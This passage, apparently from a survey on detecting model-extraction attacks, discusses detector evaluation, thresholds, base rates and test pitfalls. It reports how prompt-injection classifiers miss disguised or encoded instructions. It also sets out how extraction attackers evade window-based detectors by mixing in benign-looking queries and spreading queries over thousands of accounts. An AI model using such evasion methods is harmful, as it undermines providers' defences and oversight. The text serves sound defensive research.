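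Suppose a feature appears in one in 100,000 benign queries and one in 100 queries from the new attack family, making it 1,000 times more common in the new attacks. If no known attack query has the feature, its attack-to-benign frequency ratio in the training data is zero, so a classifier that fits that data well will rank queries with the feature as safer than an average customer's. This ranking is correct for the known attackers, who never send such queries, so more data from them would reinforce it.

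Queries from the new family may still be distinguishable from benign ones. SAME separated JBDA queries from genuine digits well, so outlier exposure failed because of what it had learned, not because the queries were indistinguishable. A provider that captures some queries from a new campaign can check this by training a new classifier to separate them from benign traffic. If the classifier succeeds on held-out queries, adding examples of the new family to the detector's training set should help.

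### Attack queries that match benign ones

If that classifier fails despite good features and plenty of examples, the attack queries may simply follow the same distribution as benign ones. No per-query rule can then separate them. Let R be the set of queries that a detector flags. Its true positive rate is P_a(R), the probability that an attack query falls in R, and its false positive rate is P_b(R). For any choice of R,

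TPR − FPR = P_a(R) − P_b(R) ≤ ½ Σₓ |p_a(x) − p_b(x)|.

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If the distance is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of benign queries can catch at most 21% of attack queries, whatever its design or training data.

An attacker may have only some queries that match benign traffic. If a share m of the attack follows the benign distribution, then at best

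TPR = (1 − m) + m · FPR,

because the detector can catch every other query but flags the matching ones only as often as it flags customers. With m at 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, the limit is 90.1%. That sounds high, but the queries that escape may be the most valuable.

In an experiment by Mei and colleagues, an attacker queried an undefended CIFAR-10 model with a mix of CIFAR-100 photographs and 5,000 images like those the model was trained on. The resulting clone had 89.44% accuracy, compared with 70.48% when the attacker used the 5,000 images alone. A per-query detector that removed every CIFAR-100 photograph would therefore lower the clone's accuracy by about 19 points. If the attacker had only 500 images like the training data, the same detector would leave a clone with 36.28% accuracy, so the protection depends heavily on how many such images the attacker can find.

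*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* treats this limit as inherent in every method that looks for out-of-distribution queries. It notes that public datasets, search engines and data vendors offer large amounts of unlabelled data from almost any field. It therefore recommends more work on watermarks and fingerprints, which help an owner recognise a stolen model afterwards. For language models, even detectors that judged 50 queries at a time flagged at most 5% of the batches that Liu, Zhao and colleagues drew from their ordinary prompt pool.

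### Benign customers with unusual queries

A detector can also fail when legitimate customers send unusual images. Experiments usually don't reveal this problem because their benign queries come from the same collection as the target model's training data.

Mei and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the benign queries. They attacked the CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-100 photographs throughout. The benign queries were first CIFAR-10's own test images, then photographs from STL-10, which has higher resolution and shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They did the same for the MNIST model with USPS, whose images of digits are smaller and noisier.

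| Target | Benign queries | AUROC of the confidence test | Attack queries missed when 95% of benign queries pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 89.14% | 34.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 77.41% | 57.80% |
| MNIST | MNIST test images | 98.65% | 5.26% |
| MNIST | USPS | 81.89% | 56.81% |

On MNIST, a nearly perfect detector began missing more than half the attack queries, although the attacker had changed nothing. The energy score's AUROC on CIFAR-10 similarly fell from 90.45% to 80.21%. Restricting the STL-10 customers to three classes of object made little further difference to the confidence test (76.84%), because it evaluates each image separately and doesn't take into account the mixture of classes a customer sends.

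In the KnockoffNets attack on the MNIST model, the queries were EMNIST images of handwritten digits, which the model is meant to classify. SAME's AUROC of 99.37% on this attack means it could tell EMNIST digits from MNIST digits almost without error. If a legitimate customer sent the same EMNIST images, SAME would give them the same scores, so a threshold that catches nearly all of the attack would also block nearly all of that customer's queries. Xie and colleagues counted only MNIST images as benign, so their false positive rates don't include these false positives.

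Adding more kinds of attack to the training set can't correct errors caused by missing benign examples. The provider needs traffic from many real customers to train the detector and to measure its error rate. That traffic can contain unnoticed attacks, but without it, the detector's only examples of normal use come from the developer's own test set.

### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

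When all the malicious examples come from one collection and all the benign ones from another, a classifier can succeed by learning to tell the collections apart. It also does well on the usual test, because the test queries come from the same collections as the training queries.

The best measurements come from classifiers of malicious prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious (mainly harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections). Fomin ran each prompt through the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and trained a logistic regression on the model's internal activations. The AUROC was 99.6% in ordinary cross-validation, which splits every dataset between training and testing, but 91.2% when Fomin withheld each dataset in turn from training and tested on it. Across four language models, the gap ranged from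 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Fomin then looked for the cause. A separate classifier, trained to name the dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time, so the features clearly contained the information needed for a shortcut. To find which features the detector used in this way, Fomin compared each feature's weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight w_j^(−i) after removing dataset i:

r_j = minᵢ ( w_j^(−i) / w_j ).

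An r_j near 1 means the feature matters equally whichever dataset is missing. Suppose a feature that responds to email formatting has a weight of −2.0, so it makes a prompt look benign. If the weight shrinks to −0.2 when a collection of company emails is removed, r_j is at most 0.1, and the feature mostly served to recognise that collection. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this sort.

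Many of the datasets were wholly malicious or wholly benign, which makes the shortcut especially easy. That wasn't the only cause of the gap, since the weighted gap was 12.5 points among datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and removing the directions in the activations that identify a dataset, but none closed the gap.

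Fomin did not study model extraction, but extraction experiments on images carry the same risk. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* notes that many benchmark collections have identifiable characteristics. Its classifier also worked on OpenImages, so it had learned more than how to recognise ImageNet. But its benign test images always came from the same collection as its benign training images. A classifier that recognised only that one collection of bird photographs, and flagged everything else, could have produced the same results, but it would also have flagged customers' own photographs of birds.

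### Are attack queries out of distribution?

Many of these detectors assume that attackers send out-of-distribution queries and customers don't. *MISLEADER* (2025) calls this assumption increasingly unreliable and proposes a defence that doesn't judge queries at all. The provider instead serves answers from an ensemble of models distilled from the original, designed to stay accurate for customers while being hard to copy. *ADS-C* (2026), which alters the probabilities that a classifier returns, likewise describes the assumption as futile against attackers who have in-distribution data.

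*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) still assumes that the defender knows attack queries are likely to be out of distribution. It protects graph neural networks, which process data about connected items such as the members of a social network, and calibrates the defence with auxiliary outliers that differ from the attacker's queries. Mei and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that benign and malicious queries differ as a whole. This suits a detector that judges windows of queries, but single queries may be hard to classify if the two groups differ only on average.

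Published research makes the assumption look safer than it is. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers. Nearly half used images unrelated to the target's task, while only 18% used problem-domain data, meaning images that suit the task but come from another source. The researchers consider problem-domain attacks potentially the most threatening, because such images are now easy to collect and produce highly effective clones. Their own attacks on CIFAR-10 models used CINIC-10, a different collection of images of the same kinds of object.

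They also attacked with realistic images generated by a diffusion model, chosen to approximate the target's subject matter. These attacks used at most 45,000 queries and matched earlier data-free attacks that needed about a hundred times as many. The study evaluated the clones but did not test how well a detector would catch the queries. Still, a perfect AUROC against DFME's images on MNIST is little evidence that a detector would catch realistic generated images of objects such as trucks.

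Defenders of the assumption, including Mei and colleagues, reply that an attacker with plenty of in-distribution data has no need to steal a model. Experiments in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, by Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), partly support this argument. They gave an attacker different shares of the CIFAR-10 training images, without labels, to send to a target with 95.54% accuracy. The clone reached 79.21% accuracy with 10% of the images and 92.09% with 50%. Adding out-of-distribution queries greatly helped an attacker with 1% of the images, but improved the result by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of them.

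Shafran and colleagues also trained models on the same images with their true labels. These did about as well as the clones, so the target had contributed only labels. Extracting labels from a model isn't always cheaper than buying them. Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images commercially would cost $2,000 to $2,400 by their estimate. To be cheaper, an attack with 20 million queries would have to cost less than $0.00012 per query, while one with 3,000 well-chosen images could cost up to $0.80 per image.

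But an attacker who has images may still lack labels. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that extraction can be the cheapest way to label medical data, which would otherwise take a specialist's time. They also accept that any defence able to stop an attacker who sends only in-distribution queries would spoil the service for customers.

Even so, a detector that catches only out-of-distribution queries can make an attack harder by forcing attackers to find suitable images themselves. Shafran and colleagues modified their target model to give consistent but false answers whenever its confidence was low. Attackers with few genuine images, who relied on extra out-of-distribution queries, fell back towards the accuracy they would have had without those queries, and sometimes below it.

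How much this defence protects a model depends on how hard suitable inputs are to obtain. The assumption that attackers lack them is most reasonable for a model such as a retina scan classifier, since few people outside medicine have large collections of scans, and weaker for a model that recognises everyday objects. Shafran and colleagues found the defence less useful for text. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the false answers were less effective against attackers who sent sentences from Wikipedia, because these resembled the genuine inputs.

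## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

A provider can estimate a detector's false positive rate without attack data, because the rate depends only on how often benign queries score above the threshold λ. The true positive rate depends on the scores of attack queries, which the provider cannot learn from benign traffic. If λ were set for a 1% false positive rate, a detector that scored queries at random would meet that target but catch only 1% of attack queries.

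The two versions of FPR95 differ in the same way. Xie and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of attack queries, which a provider can't do without having those queries. Mei and colleagues set it to let 95% of benign queries pass. A provider could do that before any attack, but one false alarm in every twenty benign queries would be far too many for most services.

### Choosing the threshold

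The obvious way to limit false positives to 1% is to score benign queries that the detector didn't train on and set the threshold so that 1% of them score higher. About half the time, the resulting detector flags more than 1% of later benign queries, because a sample is roughly as likely to contain too few high-scoring queries as too many. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) used this method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5%, and only about half of the thresholds kept the true false positive rate within the limit.

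Their solution is a slightly stricter threshold. The provider sorts its n held-out benign scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th score as the threshold. The probability that the true false positive rate exceeds the limit α is then at most

Σ_(j=k to n) C(n, j) · (1 − α)^j · α^(n−j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The provider takes the smallest k for which this sum is no more than δ, the risk it is willing to accept. Suppose α is 1% and δ is 5%. With 1,000 benign queries, four of them score above the resulting threshold, compared with ten under the obvious method. With 10,000 queries, the numbers are 83 and 100, so a larger sample gives the same guarantee at a smaller cost in detection.

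If the sample of held-out benign queries is too small, even its highest score is not a safe threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the minimum sample size as the smallest n for which (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, where α is the target false positive rate and δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it. With δ at 5%, a provider needs 299 benign queries to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%, and 2,995 to keep it at or below 0.1%.

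A related method converts each score into a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual the score would be for a benign query. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the formula

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out benign queries that score at least S(x)) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 benign queries score at least as high as a new query, the new query's p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A provider that flags every query with a p-value of 1% or less would flag it. This rule keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%, averaged over the benign samples the provider might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that the rate for one particular sample can be well above the target, and that this is more likely with small samples.

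All of these guarantees assume that later benign queries resemble the held-out ones. Khilar's thresholds produced far more false alarms than intended in later weeks, so a provider has to reset its threshold regularly using recent traffic. But recent traffic may contain attacks that nobody has noticed. Bashari and colleagues find that such contamination usually makes the threshold too high. Suppose 1% of the sample scores above the threshold, but six in ten of those queries are undiscovered attacks. Only about 0.4% of benign queries then trigger an alarm, and the detector misses attack queries that a lower threshold could have caught within the 1% limit.

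Deleting the highest-scoring queries from the sample doesn't fix this, because some of them come from unusual customers, and removing those lowers the threshold too far and causes extra false alarms. Bashari and colleagues instead have people check a limited number of the highest-scoring examples, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. This is hard for extraction attacks, because a reviewer often can't recognise one from the text of a prompt alone.

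Contamination does more damage when the benign sample also determines the score. Liu, Guo and Dong added attack queries to the benign traffic that their group-level detector compares each new batch against. When attack queries made up 5% of that traffic, the detector flagged 62.7% of benign batches, up from 1.1%, because those batches now looked unusual.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Precision is the share of flagged queries that are malicious. If malicious queries make up a share π of traffic, and the detector has a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F, then

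precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Xie and colleagues varied π when they tested SAME, their reconstruction-based detector, on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table below gives the precision, calculated from their FPR95, at the threshold that catches 95% of malicious queries.

| Malicious share of queries | AUROC | AUPR | FPR95 | Precision at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.91% | 50.91% | 61.20% | 1.5% |
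| 5% | 87.22% | 70.90% | 61.20% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 87.64% | 79.53% | 60.45% | 14.9% |
| 30% | 88.84% | 90.94% | 51.40% | 44.2% |
| 50% | 89.39% | 94.23% | 47.20% | 66.8% |
| 90% | 89.39% | 95.98% | 47.88% | 94.7% |

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on π, the share of queries that are malicious, so the differences in those columns probably come from which queries happened to be in each test set. Precision falls from 66.8% to 1.5% when π drops from 50% to 1%, because it depends directly on π.

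Suppose a provider receives 100,000 queries, 1,000 of them malicious. At the threshold for 95% detection, SAME catches 950 attack queries but also flags 61.2% of the 99,000 benign ones, or about 60,600. Only about one alarm in 65 is correct. If the provider refuses to answer flagged queries, it turns away most of its customers' requests. If it sends the flagged queries to analysts instead, they have to read more than 61,000 to find the 950 attacks.

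A false positive rate of 1% would produce 990 false alarms. If the detector still caught 950 attack queries, its precision would be 49%. SAME can't do this on CIFAR-10, because catching even 90% of malicious queries when they are this rare means flagging 46.62% of benign ones. Xie and colleagues don't report how many attack queries SAME catches at a false positive rate of 1%. If it caught 300 of the 1,000, its precision would be 23%. Catching the same 300 at a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise precision to 75%. SAME's AUPR is 50.91%, while random scoring would give about 1%, so attack queries must make up a much larger share of the highest-scoring queries than of the traffic as a whole. This suggests that a strict threshold could be useful.

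A provider rarely knows π, the fraction of queries that are malicious, because some attacks are undiscovered and the fraction can rise suddenly when a campaign begins. It can still calculate the precision for several plausible values of π. For at least half of all alarms to be correct, the false positive rate F must be at most πT / (1 − π), where T is the true positive rate. If one query in 10,000 is malicious and the detector catches half of them, the limit is 0.005%. Guaranteeing a rate that low by the method of Tong and colleagues would take about 60,000 held-out benign queries.

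### A test procedure

The provider should first split its attack data into training and test sets by campaign, keeping all queries from one campaign in the same set. If it split Alibaba's prompts at random, the same added instruction would appear in both sets, and a detector that had only memorised the instruction would get a perfect result. The classifier in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* was 100% accurate after a random split, in which 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. It was 75.5% accurate on a test where most attacks were of types absent from training.

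Fomin found that the size of this effect is hard to predict. On one collection of prompts, the detector's accuracy was 94.5% when it had trained on other prompts from the same collection and 69.1% when it hadn't. On another, the two figures were 97.9% and 96.7%.

Campaigns that share accounts should stay in the same split, since some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. For the same reason, the provider should divide benign queries by customer, and it should reserve some customers for setting the threshold. It should then keep the threshold fixed for the rest of the test.

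The next step is to withhold one attack family at a time, train on the others and measure how much of the withheld family the detector catches. The provider should report each family separately because an average can hide a complete failure. In the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the detector of Liu, Guo and Dong averaged 50% across two attacks because it flagged every batch of queries that QEDKS generated but none of the batches that the other attack took unchanged from the prompt pool. The prompt-injection classifier likewise caught 88.1% of instructions broken into pieces but only 18.2% of those with disguised wording, after training on neither type.

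Fomin warns that testing on a withheld dataset still overstates the detector's performance if that dataset was made with the same methods as the remaining ones. A provider should therefore treat KnockoffNets and ActiveThief as one family if both draw on the same photographs.

A separate test should follow the order of events, with earlier traffic used for training and setting the threshold and later traffic for testing. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, describe how mixing past and future data makes security detectors look better than they are. The training labels should also use only what was known at the cut-off. If investigators identified a January campaign only in March, a detector trained in February couldn't have used the campaign's queries as malicious examples. Those queries would more likely have been among the benign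 examples.

The provider also has to include benign customers who send unusual queries. Adding 24 examples of disguised and broken-up instructions to the prompt-injection classifier's training data had a serious drawback in further tests, which used kinds of encoding absent from that data. Detection of malicious encoded prompts rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts correctly let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The training data included no harmless prompts in such forms, so the classifier learned to treat the encoding itself as a sign of attack. The main test had shown an improvement with almost no downside because none of its benign prompts were encoded.

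For an extraction detector, unusual customers might be companies that run standard mathematics tests, developers who send thousands of prompts from one template, people who write in a less common language, and customers with permission to distil the model. The false positive rate needs to be measured separately for each group. If a group sends 1% of benign queries and the detector flags 40% of that group's queries, this adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate but makes the service nearly useless for the group.

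To estimate the value of more attack data, the provider can retrain the detector on sets of different sizes and plot its detection rate against the number of attack queries, then separately against the number of attack families. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* made a similar comparison. Training on 25%, 50% and 100% of the prompts gave accuracies of 76.2%, 72.0% and 75.5%, so a larger set didn't consistently help. Adding 24 examples of missing attack types helped far more. The provider can use its plots to decide whether to pay analysts to label more of a known campaign or to look for new ones.

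Finally, the provider should report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, which it can set based on how many false alarms it can handle. Classifiers with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at such rates. Arp and colleagues compared a neural network that looks for security flaws in code with a much simpler linear classifier. The AUROCs were 98.4% and 98.6%, but at a false positive rate of 2.9%, the neural network found 81.8% of the flaws and the linear classifier found 96.3%.

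### How much a small test set proves

Suppose a detector catches all 300 attack queries in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the queries are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − m)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that probability falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A convenient approximation is 3/n, where n is the number of queries. The result would be good evidence that the detector misses few attack queries of this kind.

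Queries from one campaign are rarely independent. If a detector recognises a template, it will probably catch nearly every query written from it, and if it doesn't, it may miss them all. The within-campaign correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if missing one query says nothing about the others, and 1 if the detector always catches or misses a whole campaign. With n queries in campaigns of c queries each, the number of independent queries that would be equally informative is roughly

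n_eff = n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ).

If the 300 queries come from three campaigns of 100 and ρ is 0.5, n_eff is 300/50.5, or about six. The upper bound on the miss rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/6), about 39%.

| Within-campaign correlation | Equivalent independent queries | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 28 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 39% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

These bounds are approximate because the formula for n_eff comes from the variance of an average. They still show why adding queries from the same campaigns hardly helps. With 10,000 queries from each of the three campaigns and ρ still at 0.5, n_eff remains about six. With ten queries from each of 30 campaigns, again 300 queries in total, n_eff is about 55 and the bound falls to about 5%.

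A provider can't estimate ρ from a test in which the detector missed nothing, because there are no misses to compare. It has to assume a value or take one from an earlier test that had misses. If the test does have misses, the provider can estimate how much the detection rate varies by resampling whole campaigns instead of single queries.

Some of the impressive figures in the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues come from very small tests. The detector of Liu, Guo and Dong has a reported false positive rate of 0%, measured on four held-out benign batches. Even if those batches were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 53%. PRADA's false positive rate of 25% means that it flagged one batch. The perfect detection of QEDKS was measured on 20 batches. If these were independent, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 14%, but all 20 came from one run of the attack, which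 started from three seed questions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

These bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test, so a detector that catches a thousand independent KnockoffNets queries may still miss every JBDA query.

### Common faults in published tests

Arp and colleagues list ten common faults in research that applies machine learning to computer security. They reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences over the previous decade, on subjects such as malware and network intrusion, and found at least three of the faults in every paper. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. The problem was discussed in the text in only 22% of instances.

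The list is several years old, but *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends it to anyone designing an experiment. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) adds nine faults specific to security research with language models.

The table applies the ten faults to papers on extraction detectors.

| Fault | Sign in a paper |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | All benign queries come from the target model's own test set, or all attack queries from one public collection |
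| Inaccurate labels | Every query from a suspicious account counts as malicious, and nobody checked a sample |
| Data snooping | The split is random by query, ignores dates, or comes after preprocessing of the whole dataset |
| Spurious correlations | Malicious and benign queries come from different sources, and the paper doesn't examine which features the detector uses |
| Biased choice of settings | The paper picks the threshold with the best test result and mentions no separate data for choosing it |
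| Weak baseline | The paper compares only complex detectors, with no logistic regression or simple rule |
| Unsuitable measure | The paper gives only accuracy or AUROC |
| Ignored base rate | Half the test queries are malicious, and the paper never converts its false positive rate into a number of alarms |
| Laboratory-only testing | The researchers simulated all the traffic and don't discuss what would differ in a real service |
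| Unsuitable threat model | No attacker in the test tries to avoid the detector |

Several of these faults often occur together. Arp and colleagues trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps, but only 84.6% when they took both kinds from Google's store. In the first experiment, the web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned where the apps came from. Accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the problem, since it fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one.

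When most of the test data is malicious, a detector can get a high F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, by flagging everything. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, 66% of the test prompts were attacks, so flagging every prompt gave an F1 score of 79.5%. The trained classifier scored lower, at 77.9%, even though it wrongly flagged few benign prompts.

A simple baseline can show that a test is too easy. Arp and colleagues used a recording of network traffic from a simulated attack. An elaborate set of neural networks had an AUROC of 96.8% on this recording, while a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows reached 99.8%. The simulated attack increased traffic so obviously that the test gave no reason to use the more complex detector. A comparable check for extraction would be to search the attack prompts for a few repeated phrases before training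 a classifier. If the search catches most of them, the test gives little evidence of how a classifier would handle attack prompts without those phrases.

A flawed test can still be informative. Xie and colleagues took all their benign queries from the same collections as the target models' training data, which probably makes their false positive rates too low. But they tested every detector on the same queries, so their results are useful for comparing detectors. Omitting a test against an evasive attacker is harder to excuse. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the detector works and looks for its weaknesses, as Yao and colleagues did when they tested FDINet.

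## Judging groups of queries when single queries do not suffice

A per-query score that barely separates attackers from customers can become useful when a provider averages it over many queries. Random differences between queries largely cancel out in the average, while a consistent difference between attackers and customers remains.

Suppose benign queries score 0 on average and attack queries score d, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the queries are independent, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the gap between an attacker and a customer grows from d to d√n standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this gives

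AUROC = Φ(d√n / √2), and TPR = Φ(d√n − 2.33) at a false positive rate of 1%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With d = 0.36, a single query has an AUROC of only 60%.

| Queries averaged | AUROC | Attackers caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 84% | 19% |
| 64 | 98% | 71% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In practice, one customer's queries usually resemble each other. A hospital with an old scanner sends thousands of slightly odd images, so its average score stays odd however many the provider includes. If two scores from the same account have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which never falls below r. With r at 0.1, averaging over 64 queries catches 10% of attackers instead of 71%, and averaging over an unlimited number catches only 12%.

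An attacker can also dilute the signal by mixing in ordinary queries. If attack queries make up a share ρ of the batch, the average shifts by ρd instead of d, and the provider needs 1/ρ² times as many queries for the same separation. At a share of 5%, this raises the number from 64 to 25,600.

Experiments by Liu, Guo and Dong show how much averaging can help with text. Two scores with AUROCs of 49.5% and 70.1% on single queries caught 99.3% and 100% of pure attack batches when averaged over 1,500 queries, although they also flagged 12.5% and 14.2% of benign batches. The first score was no better than chance on single queries, and its success on batches depended on flagging unusually low averages as well as unusually high ones. In a separate comparison, it caught 98.0% of pure attack batches under this rule, but 64.3% when flagging only deviations in the expected direction. Attack queries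 probably scored higher than benign ones in some tests and lower in others. Averaging also amplifies a difference in the wrong direction. A version of the energy score caught none of the pure attack batches in three of the fourteen tests.

### Comparing an account's queries with each other

PRADA, a detector from 2019, raises an alarm when the distances between an account's queries don't follow a normal distribution. This test is suited to detecting JBDA, whose queries mix genuine seed images with altered ones and so produce irregular distances.

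A KnockoffNets attacker sends photographs from one natural collection, and the distances between them look about as normal as those between a customer's queries. When Mei and colleagues simulated an attacker who sent CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 model, PRADA's AUROC was 41.80%, worse than chance. The distances hardly changed when CIFAR-10 images made up as much as 30% of the attacker's queries.

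The result also depended on which customers PRADA had to distinguish from the attacker. When the attack stayed the same but the customers sent STL-10 photographs, the AUROC rose to 91.26%. It was 69.41% when they sent photographs of only seven classes of object, and 97.50% when they sent only three. PRADA responds to how varied a set of images is, which is a poor indicator of whether the images suit the target model.

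PRADA needs no attack data because it assumes that attackers mix queries from clearly different sources. It found every attack without a false alarm in its original tests, but when Liu, Guo and Dong applied the original procedure to text, it flagged 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams.

### Comparing an account's queries with the training data

D-ADD, the defence proposed by Mei and colleagues, checks whether an account's latest queries resemble the target model's training data. For each class, the provider stores the mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r of the training images' features, taken from the target's own encoder. When a query arrives, the detector adds it to a window of the account's last N queries and sorts the window by predicted class. It computes the mean μ_a and covariance Σ_a of each class in the window and then the squared Fréchet distance

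d_c = ‖μ_r − μ_a‖² + tr[Σ_r + Σ_a − 2(Σ_r Σ_a)^½],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The window's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries in each class.

With a single feature, the distance reduces to (μ_r − μ_a)² + (σ_r − σ_a)², where σ is a standard deviation. Suppose the training images of dogs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the images from one account that the model labels as dogs have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The distance between the two sets is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. If 12 of the 16 queries in the window are in this class and the other four are in a class with a distance of 0.5, the score is 0.75 × 3.25 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.56.

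Calculating distances separately for each class protects customers who use only a few classes from false alarms. If a customer sends only dog images, those queries differ greatly from the training set as a whole, but not from the dog images in it. A version that ignored classes performed poorly in tests with customers who used only a few classes.

The detector also adjusts each query's features before computing the distances:

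f_new = (1 − α)f + α Σ_c ŷ_c μ_c,

where ŷ_c is the predicted probability of class c. If the model is confident that a blurred photograph shows a dog, the adjustment moves its features towards the centre of the dog class. If the model is unsure, no single class attracts the features strongly. On CIFAR-100 with a window of 32, the adjustment cut the share of attack queries missed when 95% of benign ones pass from more than 30% to less than 5%.

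The provider sets the threshold without attack data by choosing how much test accuracy to give up, which was 0.01% in the experiments.

The table below compares AUROCs. The window held 16 queries for the first three models and 32 for the others. The estimates in the fourth column come from applying the averaging formula to the single-query results.

| Target model | Attack images | Confidence, single query | Confidence, averaged over the window (estimate) | D-ADD |
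|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | clothing | 98.65% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | handwritten digits | 59.90% | 84% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.14% | over 99.9% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.79% | over 99.9% | 98.84% |
| Flowers | indoor scenes | 84.41% | over 99.9% | 99.79% |

D-ADD does much better than the confidence test, but it uses 16 or 32 queries where the confidence test uses one. Mei and colleagues didn't test confidence averaged over several queries. If the estimates are roughly right, using more queries could explain the whole gain on four of the five models, and the more elaborate score clearly helps only on the clothing model. When a window contains only one query from a class, Σ_a is zero and d_c becomes that query's squared distance from the class centre plus a constant. The score for a customer whose 16 images are spread over ten classes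 is therefore close to an average of per-query distances.

Both the estimates and the experiments probably overstate how well window-based detection works. In the experiment on window size, each benign window was a random sample of test images, so its queries were nearly independent. A real customer's images often share a camera, background or subject.

Customers who sent STL-10 photographs to the CIFAR-10 model are a harder test for D-ADD. Its AUROC was still 99.04%, and it missed 5.69% of attack queries at the threshold that let 95% of benign queries pass. However, a provider that sets the threshold using CIFAR-10 test images may flag more of these customers than it intended, and the paper doesn't report their false positive rate at that threshold.

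### How an attacker gets around the window

Instead of using attack data, D-ADD assumes that customers' queries, taken together, resemble the training data more than attackers' queries do. An attacker can try to defeat it by mixing in benign-looking images. Suppose a window of queries passes if at least 5% of them look benign, and the attacker has H benign-looking images. By placing 19 other queries after each one, the attacker can get up to 20H queries past the detector if the window is long. Mei and colleagues calculate a limit of 16H for a window of 16 queries, so shorter windows are somewhat harder to exploit.

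When the attacker mixed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 photographs, D-ADD reduced the clone's accuracy from 89.44% to 27.46%. But the 5,000 images alone give a clone with 70.48% accuracy, so this attacker would get a more accurate clone by leaving out the photographs.

Spreading queries over many accounts is a more serious threat. If each account sends only eight queries, the training examples that the provider put in the 16-query window at the start still fill at least half of it. The CIFAR-10 attack, with its 50,000 queries, would then need 6,250 accounts. Mei and colleagues regard needing thousands of accounts as a significant burden, but the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 used about 24,000.

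### Clone accuracy and the choice of response

Mei and colleagues also compare D-ADD with three earlier defences by the accuracy of a KnockoffNets clone:

| Target model | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Ensemble | Categorical Inference Poisoning | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.23% | 83.5% | 51.34% | 87.23% | 10.18% |
| FashionMNIST | 48.67% | 27.5% | 15.28% | 31.42% | 10.00% |
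| CIFAR-10 | 87.11% | 77.2% | 68.50% | 75.59% | 12.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.31% | 51.0% | 41.16% | 32.77% | 3.15% |
| Flowers | 82.35% | 27.2% | 30.15% | 12.93% | 6.88% |

These figures combine how well each defence detects an attack with how it alters its answers, and the ensemble doesn't flag attacks. A fair comparison of the detectors would give all of them the same response. Detection still matters a great deal, because with thresholds that let 95% of benign queries pass, the confidence test would miss about 17,000 of the 50,000 attack queries on CIFAR-10, while D-ADD would miss about 15.

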